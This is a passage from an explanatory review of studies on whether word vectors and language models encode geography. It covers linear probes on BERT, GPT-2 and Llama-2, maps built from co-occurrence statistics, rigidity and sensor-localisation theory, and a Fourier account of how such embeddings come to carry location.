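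As a control, they shuffled the labels among the places, fitted the same probe again, and repeated this ten times. For coordinates and population they then calculated the "probe error reduction":

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}$$

A score of 1 means the probe is perfect, and a score of 0 means it does no better than its control. With BERT-large, for example, the linear probe missed cities by 3,077 km on average and the control missed by 6,911 km, so the error reduction was $1 - 3077/6911 = 0.555$. For borders, the researchers subtracted the control's accuracy from the probe's.

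| Model | City error, linear probe (km) | Control error (km) | Error reduction | Border accuracy | Border control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 6,870 | 0.498 | 84.9% | 49% |
| BERT-base | 3,780 | 6,920 | 0.454 | 85.6% | 51% |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 0.555 | 87.3% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 0.364 | 80.8% | 51% |
| RoBERTa-base | 4,148 | 6,894 | 0.398 | 81.7% | 51% |
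| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 0.466 | 84.3% | 52% |

Liétard and colleagues summarise the coordinate errors as 2,500–5,000 km, but their results range from 2,612 km for Word2Vec on cities with the neural network to 5,658 km for GPT-2 on countries with the linear probe. They describe the predictions as fairly accurate by continent but not precise. They also found that cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries.

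They concluded that testing only local relations is not enough, because every model scored above 80% on borders despite these errors.

Barenholtz says that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the study for using small models and only a few hundred cities. The criticism about model size is fair, but the one about cities is not, because the study used thousands of them. Only the countries numbered a few hundred.

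### Problems with the comparison

The results for borders (over 80% correct) and coordinates (thousands of kilometres off) are on different scales, but applying the error-reduction formula to borders makes them comparable. BERT-large was wrong on 12.7% of pairs and its control on about 49%, an error reduction of 0.74. GPT-2 gets 0.61, and the other models fall in between. For the coordinates of countries, with the same kind of neural network, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. Borders still score higher, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

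The border test was not saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense either. An accuracy of 87% leaves room for improvement, and it ranked the models in a similar order to the linear probe for city coordinates, with BERT-large first and GPT-2 last in both. The border test was probably closer to stagnation, because the top four models were within three percentage points of each other. The world has a little over 300 land borders, so a set with equal numbers of neighbours and non-neighbours would contain about 650 pairs. Even if the researchers tested every pair, a difference of less than about four points between two models could easily be chance.

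The difficulty of the border test depends heavily on which non-neighbouring pairs it includes, and Liétard and colleagues do not state how they chose them. Only about 1% of the 30,876 possible pairs among 249 countries are neighbours. A random non-neighbouring pair will usually be on different continents, like France and Peru, so a probe can reject it by continent alone.

Suppose there are five continents with 50 countries each, and every land border lies within a continent. A probe that predicts "neighbours" whenever two countries are on the same continent gets all the real neighbours right, and about 80% of random non-neighbours, because they are on different continents. If half the pairs are neighbours, its accuracy is 90%, which is better than any of the models in the study. Real continents are unequal and some neighbours are on different continents, so the exact figure would differ,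 but if the non-neighbours were random, a probe could score 81–87% without any information about borders.

Researchers who predict missing links in networks and databases have run into the same problem. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) reports that almost none of the randomly chosen unlinked pairs in standard tests share a neighbour, which makes them easy to reject. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) notes that, in databases of facts, a method can score highly just by predicting the right type of answer. If the question is which country borders France, for example, it only has to prefer countries to people and films. *CoDEx* (2020) found that telling true facts from randomly altered ones was "trivially easy" for the best models, so it uses plausible false facts selected by hand. For borders, a hard pair would be France and Poland, which both border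 Germany but not each other.

Liétard and colleagues included population as another easy comparison because it is a single number that does not depend on where other places are. They concluded that a one-dimensional property is easier to learn than a two-dimensional position, but their results are mixed. Across six models, two kinds of probe and two sets of places, population had the higher error reduction in 17 of 24 comparisons and coordinates in the other seven. For Word2Vec on cities with the neural network probe, population scored 0.507 and coordinates 0.666. For Word2Vec on countries with the linear probe, population scored −0.242, worse than with shuffled labels.

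Even the 17 favourable cases are doubtful, because the population scores use squared errors and the coordinate scores use distances. If a probe halves every error, the average distance falls by half but the average squared error falls by three quarters. An error reduction of 0.5 for coordinates is therefore roughly equivalent to 0.75 for population. After this conversion, coordinates score higher in all 24 comparisons, so the results don't show that one dimension is easier than two. They don't show that coordinates are always easier either, because some of the margins are narrow and the conversion assumes that errors are spread around their average in the same way for the probe and its control.

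The error reduction can also rise because the control got worse. On city coordinates, the neural network had a higher error reduction than the linear probe for all six models, but it was less accurate for five of them. With BERT-base, its error was 4,195 km, compared with 3,780 km for the linear probe. The neural network still had the higher error reduction because its control had an error of about 8,060 km, over 1,100 km more than the linear probe's control. When the linear probe predicted country populations, GPT-2 had both the largest error and the best error reduction, for the same reason.

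The study shows that the vectors contained rough information about location, and that good scores on pairs can occur alongside large errors on a map. It doesn't show how much of this difference arises because local relations are easier, since the tasks also differed in their probes, their scoring and possibly the difficulty of their examples.

### How neighbour relations can fix a whole map

Each local relation concerns only one pair, but many of them together can determine the whole layout. *Quantitatively Visualizing Bipartite Datasets* describes the general problem using the example of drawing a map of cities when we know only the distances between some pairs.

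We can think of each city as a joint and each known distance as a rod. If four rods form a square, we can push it into a diamond. A fifth rod along a diagonal prevents this, but we can still fold one of the two triangles over onto the other without changing the length of any rod. A sixth rod along the other diagonal prevents the fold. The structure is then globally rigid, which *Sufficient conditions for 2-dimensional global rigidity* (2021) defines to mean that the rod lengths determine the distances between all pairs of joints.

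Holding 3,527 cities rigid takes at least 7,051 rods, one for each free number in the map. That is about two rods per city, or about 0.1% of all pairs. The rods also have to be in the right places, since extra rods between French cities don't hold Spanish cities in position. Hilda Geiringer found the exact rule for the plane, as *Local and global d-rigidity are not definable in the first order logic* (2025) notes. For $n$ cities, there must be a set of $2n - 3$ rods such that no group of $k$ cities has more than $2k - 3$ of these rods within it.

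To rule out folds as well, a network with four or more joints in general position must stay rigid when we remove any one rod and stay connected when we remove any two joints. A computer can check this quickly for a flat map, according to *Combining Globally Rigid Frameworks* (2011). *Necessary Conditions for the Generic Global Rigidity of Frameworks on Surfaces* (2013) proves that a network on a sphere, like a map of the round Earth, must also stay rigid when we remove any one rod.

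National borders don't meet these conditions. Even if we knew the exact distance between the capitals of every two neighbouring countries, Lisbon could be anywhere on a circle with a radius of about 500 km around Madrid, because Portugal borders only Spain.

A finer network of neighbours can do much better, even without any distances. Karbasi and Oh (2011), in *Robust Localization from Incomplete Local Information*, studied wireless sensors that can detect each other only at close range. They proved that a method called MDS-MAP can recover the sensors' layout, up to a limited error, just from which pairs detect each other. *Wireless Sensor Networks Localization Methods* (2016) describes the steps, which would work in the same way for cities:

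1. Link every two cities that are neighbours, and give each link a length of 1.
2. Estimate the distance between any two cities as the number of links in the shortest chain between them.
3. Turn these distances into a map by multidimensional scaling, a method for placing points so that their distances match a given table as well as possible.

The third step takes the matrix $D^{(2)}$ of squared distances and computes

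$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, L D^{(2)} L, \qquad L = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If the distances are exact, $B$ contains the inner products of the cities' positions, measured from their centre. Its two leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the two coordinates of the cities. The map may come out rotated or mirrored, and its unit is one link, but the true positions of three cities that are not in a line are enough to correct this.

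For $n$ places scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1, Karbasi and Oh's limit on the error is

$$\text{error} \le \frac{C}{R}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}} + o(1)$$

where $R$ is the greatest distance at which two places count as neighbours, $C$ is a constant, and the last term vanishes as $n$ grows. The number of neighbours per place only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. For 3,527 random points, the network starts to hang together at an average of about eight neighbours each.

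Real cities are harder to map from neighbour relations because they are not scattered evenly. Algiers and Marseille are about 750 km apart across the Mediterranean, but a chain of neighbouring cities through Gibraltar is closer to 2,000 km long. A chain of short links can't cross the Atlantic.

The definition of "neighbour" also matters. Unlike "within 100 km", "among the ten nearest cities" doesn't specify a length, since the ten nearest could be 20 km away in the Netherlands and hundreds of kilometres away in Siberia. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) discusses an earlier result on such lists, under which each place would need many more than $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neighbours, which is about 170 for 3,527 cities, but adds that the proof seemed incomplete. If we know the order of all the distances, including the long ones, we can recover the positions approximately, up to a similarity,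 a result that *Point Localization and Density Estimation from Ordinal kNN graphs using Synchronization* (2015) credits to Kleindessner and von Luxburg.

These results explain how a model could learn a whole map from text that mentions places together only when they are near each other. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), for example, reports that a model trained only on random walks through Manhattan encodes the layout of the streets.

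However, they don't justify the border test. Karbasi and Oh's proof allows for neighbours that fail to detect each other, but not for false links between distant places. A single false link between Lisbon and Tokyo would create a shortcut that pulls Europe and East Asia together on the map. If a probe with 87% accuracy were wrong equally often on neighbours and non-neighbours, it would produce nearly 4,000 false borders among the 30,876 pairs of countries, compared with about 300 real ones. To find out whether a model's neighbour relations contain a map, researchers would have to collect its answers for all the pairs, build a layout from them and compare it with the real map.

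## Evidence from text statistics alone

Counting how often place names occur together in ordinary text is enough to draw a rough map, without a neural network. The counts are converted into a similarity for each pair of places, and multidimensional scaling then finds a layout that fits the similarities. Sensors can be located from their neighbours in a similar way.

### Maps from newspapers and a novel

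Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the hypothesis that "cities that are located together are debated together" on 50 of the largest cities in the United States. They took samples of three to five million words each from mid-1990s issues of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times.

In a sample that small, Memphis and Nashville may never appear in the same paragraph. The researchers therefore used latent semantic analysis (LSA). LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph, then compresses it so that each word has a vector of 300 numbers. Words that occur alongside similar words get similar vectors, even if they never occur together. The similarity of two cities is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

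Louwerse and Zwaan compared the resulting map with the real one using bidimensional regression, a version of correlation for whole maps. The correlation was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Squaring these figures shows that they explain only 28%, 18% and 8% of the variance. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, their average placements correlated with the true longitudes and latitudes at 0.81 and 0.83. The corresponding correlations for the newspapers were between 0.29 and 0.61.

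Ambiguous names probably account for some of the error. The cosine similarity between New York and New Orleans was 0.88, and between New York and "a new house" it was 0.57, apparently because all three contain the word "new".

News articles also tend to open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar just because "TN" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the test on a collection of short phrases drawn from a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The correlation with geography was 0.32, so the match doesn't depend on LSA or on how news articles open, though the simpler method used about 250,000 times as much text to reach a similar score.

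As with the sensors, the map may come out mirrored. Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* that such data therefore give no information about absolute location.

The method also works on fiction. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. They also compared people who read Tolkien's texts with people who memorized a map, and both groups placed the cities similarly. The text statistics predicted the readers' placements better than the map learners'. Since Middle-earth is not a real place, the method seems to need only text that is consistent about which places are near each other.

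### Fitting coordinates to word vectors

The maps above use no coordinates until the final comparison. Researchers can extract much more by fitting a regression to the coordinates of some places and testing it on others, as with a linear probe.

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used static word vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. Each vector had 1,000 numbers and was trained by the skip-gram method on 100 billion words of news. The researchers used 60% of each set of places for fitting and kept 20% for the final test. For each property of a place, such as latitude or fertility rate, they fitted a separate logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the vector's numbers to a value between 0 and 1.

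The regression predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numeric property of countries tested. It also did well on international calling codes, which partly follow geography, since codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. For the numeric country codes of the International Organization for Standardization, which follow roughly alphabetical order, the regression did worse than guessing the average. These codes work as a natural control, since the same vectors and the same kind of formula failed on labels with little connection to what people write about countries.

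Gupta and colleagues then compared distances between the predicted positions with real distances, and did the same for the similarities of the raw vectors:

| Correlation with real distance | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw vectors | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| Distance between predicted positions | 0.49 | 0.88 |

(The cosines have a minus sign because similarity falls as distance rises.) For cities, the fitted formula explains 77% of the variance in distances, compared with 20% for the raw vectors, so the vectors contain far more information about location than one would guess from how far apart the vectors are. The improvement for countries is much smaller, probably because the training set usually includes other cities from a test city's country but nothing comparable for a test country.

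The raw vectors also had a cultural slant. German cities were much further from Spanish cities than they are in reality, and cities within each country were slightly too close together. This distortion was gone from the fitted positions, but others remained. For example, Nauru and French Polynesia appeared in the Indian Ocean, near better-known islands such as the Seychelles and Mauritius.

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used geography to compare different kinds of word vectors. They fitted a linear formula, with a penalty on large weights, to predict each city's position from its word vector. They represented positions as points on a three-dimensional globe to avoid the jump in longitude in the Pacific. They fitted the formula on 124 well-known cities spread evenly over the world and tested it on 316 others.

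| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Share of 10 nearest cities correct |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 | 42% |
| FastText | 1,686 | 34% |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 1,985 | 27% |
| GloVe, largest text collection | 2,044 | 26% |
| GloVe, smallest text collection, 50 numbers per word | 3,776 | 14% |
| Random vectors | 10,040 | 3% |

LSA, the oldest of these methods, did best. It counts words over whole documents, while skip-gram and GloVe use a window of a few words. Perhaps a document's topic is therefore a better guide to a place's location than the words beside its name.

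For most kinds of vectors, about 90% of the cities were within 2,500 km of their true positions. The worst errors came mainly from cities that share a name with someone more famous, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor), even though the researchers had already removed names of more than one word and names they recognised as ambiguous. Liétard and colleagues found an error of 3,447 km for their static vectors, which may be partly because they used different cities and predicted a different target, latitude and longitude.

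### How distance in text becomes waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives from the counts why a weighted sum of the numbers in a word vector should give a latitude.

Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. If the words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. The theory works with a table $M^\star$ of how far each pair departs from this:

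$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts gets 0, and one that occurs together three times that often gets 1.

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern, with one number for each word, that keeps its shape when we multiply it by the table. Multiplication only rescales it, and the factor is its eigenvalue. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that training skip-gram vectors is approximately the same as finding the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the number that pattern $\mu$ gives to word $i$, and $\Lambda_\mu$ is that pattern's eigenvalue, then word $i$'s vector consists of the numbers

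$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_\mu|}$$

So the question becomes what these patterns look like for places.

Karkada and colleagues assume that, apart from how common each name is, the co-occurrence of two places depends only on the distance between them. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both places by the same amount doesn't change their co-occurrence. Under this assumption, $M^\star_{ij} = C(\text{distance})$ for some function $C$, called the kernel.

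The simplest case is a ring of evenly spaced towns. Give the town at position $x$ the value $\cos(kx)$, so that the values form a wave around the ring. Multiplying by the table replaces each town's value with a weighted sum of all the towns' values, where the weight depends only on distance. The two towns at distance $\Delta$ on either side together contribute

$$C(\Delta)\left[\cos(k(x+\Delta)) + \cos(k(x-\Delta))\right] = 2\,C(\Delta)\cos(k\Delta)\cos(kx)$$

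This is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $x$. The same is true at every distance, so the wave keeps its shape and is an eigenvector.

The formula also shows why slow waves dominate. In a slow wave, $\cos(k\Delta)$ is close to 1 for all the nearby towns, where $C$ is large, so their contributions add up. In a fast wave, the contributions alternate in sign and mostly cancel. If $C$ falls off exponentially with distance, the size of each wave in the vectors is proportional to

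$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the range over which the association fades and $k_n$ is the frequency of the wave. The largest components of a vector therefore give a place's rough position, and smaller ones add detail.

On a map the waves run in two dimensions, and real places are neither evenly spaced nor arranged in a ring. Karkada and colleagues also solved the case of a line with two ends, using an exponential kernel, and found that the patterns are still waves but their frequencies shift. They had to compute the patterns numerically for unevenly spaced places.

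### Rebuilding a coordinate from waves

A linear probe can add these waves together to recover the coordinate. If positions around the ring run from −1 to 1, a standard result of Fourier analysis gives

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The slowest sine wave already explains 61% of the variance in position, the next adds 15% and the one after that 7%.

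Karkada and colleagues turned this into a general bound. Suppose the probe uses only the $r$ largest components of the vectors, and the places form a regular grid in $D$ dimensions. Then, as the number of places grows, some linear probe achieves

$$1 - R^2 \le \frac{6}{\pi^2\,(q - \sqrt{D}/2)}, \qquad q = (r/v_D)^{1/D}$$

where $v_D$ is 2 for a line and $\pi$ for a map, and the coordinates are centred on zero. The left side is the squared error as a share of the variance. For large $r$, the bound falls in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$.

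Guaranteeing an R² of about 0.94 takes 21 components on a line but about 360 on a map, because most waves on a map run diagonally and are of no use for reading off latitude or longitude separately. The bound is on squared error, so if the actual error follows it, halving the typical error in kilometres on a map takes about 16 times as many components. This fits the results from word vectors, which place most cities in roughly the right part of the world but rarely close to their true locations.

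The proof requires a map without edges, where each side joins the opposite one. This makes the task harder in one respect, because the coordinate jumps at the join, as longitude does in the Pacific. Reproducing a jump takes many fast waves. To test the prediction on real text, the researchers used word vectors computed from English Wikipedia for the years 1900 to 2020. The error on the training years fell with $r$ about as predicted. But they fitted each probe on 60 years, and as the number of components reached 60, the training error fell to zero while the error on the other years rose sharply. The bound implies that a good probe exists, but researchers with only a few labelled places may not find it.

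### A test on the American states

For geography, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous states of the US. They assumed a kernel of $10\exp(-d/20)$, where $d$ is the distance in degrees between the centres of two states, and computed the largest patterns. (The 10 can't be meant literally, because entries of $M^\star$ never exceed 2, but it only changes the scale.) They drew these patterns as coloured maps beside maps of the patterns from Wikipedia word vectors, EmbeddingGemma (which turns whole sentences into vectors), and the hidden states of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They found that the patterns agreed well and that the main ones varied slowly across the country.

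The researchers made the comparison by eye and chose the 10 and the 20 the same way. They report that other choices give much the same patterns. This makes the test robust but also lenient, because almost any rule that makes nearby states more similar would produce slow waves. The test supports the general mechanism more than exact translation symmetry.

The analysis of Gemma left out the largest pattern in the hidden states because it mainly picked out U.S. states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, and did not reflect location.

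Real text also breaks the symmetry. Wikipedia has so many articles on the world wars that the curve formed by the vectors for years has kinks at both wars. Among the German and Spanish cities in the study by Gupta and colleagues, those in the same country had more similar vectors than their distance would suggest. National borders would have no such effect if co-occurrence depended only on distance.

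### Removing the direct co-occurrences

*Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) tested whether models can reproduce a map without informative co-occurrences between city names. When every pair of names occurred together equally often, standard word-vector models could not reproduce the map, but a model that worked from stored examples could.

Karkada and colleagues got a different result with months. Vectors computed from ordinary text place the twelve months in a circle in calendar order. The researchers set the entry of $M^\star$ for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers left May out when finding the plane of the circle, because "may" has another meaning. The similarities between the new vectors for months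 even came close to the original entries that the researchers had replaced with 0.

The information must have come from other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. To check this, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries removed, and recovered the circle. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with number words such as "one" and "two".

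Their explanation is that the time of year is a latent variable, something that affects which words occur but need not appear in the text itself. Suppose each word $i$ is most common around some time of year $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left(1 + g(t - t_i)\right)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently of each other at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives

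$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\left[1 + \tilde{K}(t_i - t_j)\right]$$

where $\tilde{K}$ depends only on how far apart the two times are. Translation symmetry now follows from the model, so the researchers no longer have to assume it.

The model also explains the robustness. The table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, and removing the entries for pairs of months changes 144 of them. If many of the other words are seasonal, the eigenvalues of the slow waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the effect of the removal stays the same size, so the waves barely change.

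Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to geography, but they ran the experiment only on months. If they are right, text statistics could show that Oslo and Bergen are close together even if the two names never appeared together, because each occurs with words such as *fjord* and *krone*. This may also reconcile their result with that of Avery and colleagues. Equal co-occurrence of city names would destroy the geographic structure if the other words carried little information about location, but barely affect it if they carried a lot.

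### Why far distances blur

The theory has a consequence for the difference between decoding positions and preserving distances. What follows is an illustration with an assumed kernel, not a measurement of any model. Let every place have a vector of length 1, and let the similarity (the inner product) of two places $d$ kilometres apart be

$$s = e^{-d/1000}$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1 - s)$, which gives:

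| Distance on the ground (km) | Similarity | Distance between the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.436 |
| 500 | 0.607 | 0.887 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 1.124 |
| 2,000 | 0.135 | 1.315 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 1.409 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1.414 |

Increasing the distance between two places from 100 to 500 km doubles the distance between their vectors. Increasing it from 5,000 to 10,000 km adds only about a third of a percent, because both similarities are practically zero and the vector distance can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$. The effect depends on the assumed range. With a range of 2,200 km, about what Karkada and colleagues chose for the American states, the vector distances at 5,000 and 10,000 km would be 1.34 and 1.41.

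These vectors do not come close to keeping all distances in proportion, as a geometric similarity would. Yet a linear probe can decode positions from them very accurately. For example, a straight road 10,000 km long might have a known town every 200 km, with positions measured from the middle of the road. A probe fitted to these towns, with no constant term and almost no penalty on its weights, predicts the coordinate of a new town halfway between two known ones as 0.4975 times the sum of its two neighbours' coordinates, and no other town contributes. The new town therefore appears at 99.5% of its true coordinate, an error of at most 25 km.

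The probe succeeds by interpolating between known places close to the new one, and it hardly depends on long distances. It fails badly if we fit it without any town more than 1,000 km east of the middle of the road. A town 4,000 km east is then 3,000 km from the last known town, and its predicted coordinate is only $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of that last town's 1,000 km, which places it 50 km from the middle. A probe can therefore make good predictions for places scattered among its training places even when the distances between vectors contain almost no information about how far-off regions are arranged.

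Flattening would only partly explain why raw cosines matched real distances so poorly in the study by Gupta and colleagues. In the illustration, longer distances on the ground always give longer distances between vectors, so the rank correlation would be perfect. For the real vectors, it was only 0.40 for cities and 0.22 for countries, so something besides distance must affect them, such as language or fame. Even a small effect could change the ranking, because the vector distances for 5,000 and 10,000 km differ by only 0.005.

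### Only statistics?

Researchers disagree about what it means that text statistics contain geography. Barenholtz sees it as a simpler explanation for successful probes. Texts about places in the same region share vocabulary about language, culture and weather, so a model trained to predict words will give those places similar vectors whether or not it has built a map. He therefore uses static word vectors as a control on published probe results. Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry to the same kind of statistics, but write that models "develop a form of perceptual grounding" despite learning only from text.

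How often place names appear together in text depends partly on how the world is arranged. People trade with their neighbours, build bridges to them and fight them, and then write about it. Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that writers who know two cities are close are more likely to mention them together, so a reader can recover some of that knowledge from the text. Even if a model's vectors only reflect these word counts, they can therefore still carry information about geography.

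Text statistics, though, most directly measure how people write about places, which can differ from the facts, as in Williams's example of Poland's capital. Gatti and colleagues found that language statistics also account for specific distortions in how people judge the positions of cities. The exaggerated gap between German and Spanish cities in the raw vectors may be one such distortion, and removing it required known coordinates.

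Co-occurrence counts also leave out much of what people write about geography. "Turin is north of Genoa" and "Genoa is north of Turin" contain the same words, so both add the same amounts to the table, and a system limited to such counts can't tell them apart. A language model that takes word order into account could, and it might then place a small town correctly from a single sentence.

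## Evidence from linear probes on large language models

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted coordinate probes to far larger models than Liétard and colleagues had used, and to about ten times as many places. Most later work on coordinate probes starts from their data. They studied Llama-2 models, which date from 2023, so their scores are a historical baseline rather than a measure of current models.

### The places and their names

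For their world map, Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of towns, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They kept 39,585 places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. A second set of 29,997 places in the contiguous United States added counties, zip codes and colleges. A third set, from the city government's records, had 19,838 places in New York City, such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark kept buildings in the same complex, such as an airport, together in either the training set or the test set.

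Some of the names contain clues to their location. About a quarter of the world names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, where they read the hidden state, would not be the name of a state. But the model processes "Iowa" before it reaches "County", so the hidden state there can still contain it. The researchers also noticed that the data had many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so a probe could learn to associate stations with Britain.

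### Scores on the three maps

The researchers fitted a separate ridge probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and of six smaller models called Pythia. They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units. These are the R² scores on test places for Llama-2, using hidden states from 60% of the way through the layers:

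| Places | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

With the world score of 0.911, typical errors can still be several hundred kilometres. In New York, a score of 0.359 means the typical error is 80% of the standard deviation of the places' positions, so the probe is only slightly more accurate than always guessing the middle of the city.

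The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most two hundredths on any of the three maps. For the 70B model it had over two million weights, compared with about 8,000 per coordinate for the linear probe, and it did worse in New York, probably because it overfitted. Gurnee and Tegmark took the small gains as strong evidence that the models represent space linearly, "or at the very least" that location is linearly decodable. The comparison supports only the second, weaker claim, because a nonlinear probe adds little when a linear one already works, whatever the rest of the vector looks like.

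Probe accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that early and middle layers retrieve information about a subject and usually place it at the last token of the subject's name. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia. The researchers suspected that this was because Llama-2 was trained on more text, two trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion.

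### How much the spelling explains

A probe can partly predict a place's location from the spelling of its name, without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used the same names and the same training and test split, but replaced the hidden states with counts of the two- to four-character letter sequences in each name. He tried linear and nonlinear formulas and kept the best. The predictions scored 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York.

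Garg then asked how much of the variance that spelling left unexplained the Llama-2 probes could explain:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

For the 70B model, this is $(0.911 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61) = 0.77$ on the world map and 0.75 on the US map. During training, the model must therefore have learned most of the geographic information that isn't in the names.

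In New York the 70B model's score was within the margin of error of the spelling score, and the 7B model's was clearly below it. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, which may be all the probe picked up. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model had its best relative performance on New York, and suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of cities. Garg points out that larger models might just be better at using the clues in the names.

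### Prompts and principal components

If the hidden state for a place always contained its location in the same form, the words before the name would hardly matter. Prompts that asked the 70B model for the place's latitude and longitude, or said that the place was in the US, made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. But putting ten random tokens before each name lowered accuracy by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing the names in capitals lowered it less. Each place had its own random tokens, so they probably added variation unrelated to location that the probe had to filter out.

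The researchers also tested whether location was a large part of the vectors or a faint trace that a probe with thousands of weights could detect. They fitted probes to only the largest few principal components of the hidden states, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The first several components mainly separated types of place, such as towns and natural features. With a few more components, the predicted coordinates were in roughly the right order, as measured by rank correlation, but R² rose much more slowly.

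Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that location must account for enough variance to show up in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its other weights to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. This counts against the faint-trace explanation. However, even a very rough map can produce a high rank correlation. If a probe sorted places into three equal bands from west to east and ordered the places within each band at random, its rank correlation with longitude would be 0.89. The slow waves that Karkada and colleagues derive from text statistics would also give a rough position from a few components and add detail only gradually.

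### Is the map in the model or in the probe?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. The model might represent only which country each place is in. Suppose it has a separate direction $e_c$ for each country $c$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and the vector for a place is simply the direction of its country. A probe for latitude can then use the weights

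$$a = \sum_c \text{lat}_c \, e_c$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the average latitude of the country's training places. Multiplying $a$ by the vector of any Italian place gives the average latitude of Italy. The result looks like a world map, with every place at the centre of its country, but the probe learned where the countries are from the labels, as it could with the shuffled country clusters described earlier.

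To test whether the model had only a separate direction for each country, the researchers fitted the probe with one country left out, predicted the positions of that country's places, and repeated this for each country. If it had only these directions, the probe could not have located the missing country. A ridge probe's weights are always a combination of its training vectors, and with Italy left out, Italy's direction would be at right angles to all of them. The probe would not use that direction and would put every Italian place at the average position of the training places.

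For the 70B model, leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the proximity error from 0.071 to 0.164. This error is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is. Leaving out an American state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to the 0.5 expected from random predictions.

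A score of 0.164 is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, but 0.5 is too easy a standard for this test. The probe of the country-only model would put missing places at the centre of the map, which is a better guess than a random point. If places were spread evenly over a disc, and the probe put each missing place at the centre and all the others in their correct positions, the average proximity error would be about 0.29. The real baseline to compare with 0.164 would depend on how the places are distributed.

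The direction of the predictions is better evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predicted centre of each country left out of the probe's training data. It usually lay in the right direction from the average location of the training places, but not at the right position. A probe that relied only on a separate internal direction for each country would have no way to predict the right geographic direction for a country it hadn't been trained on.

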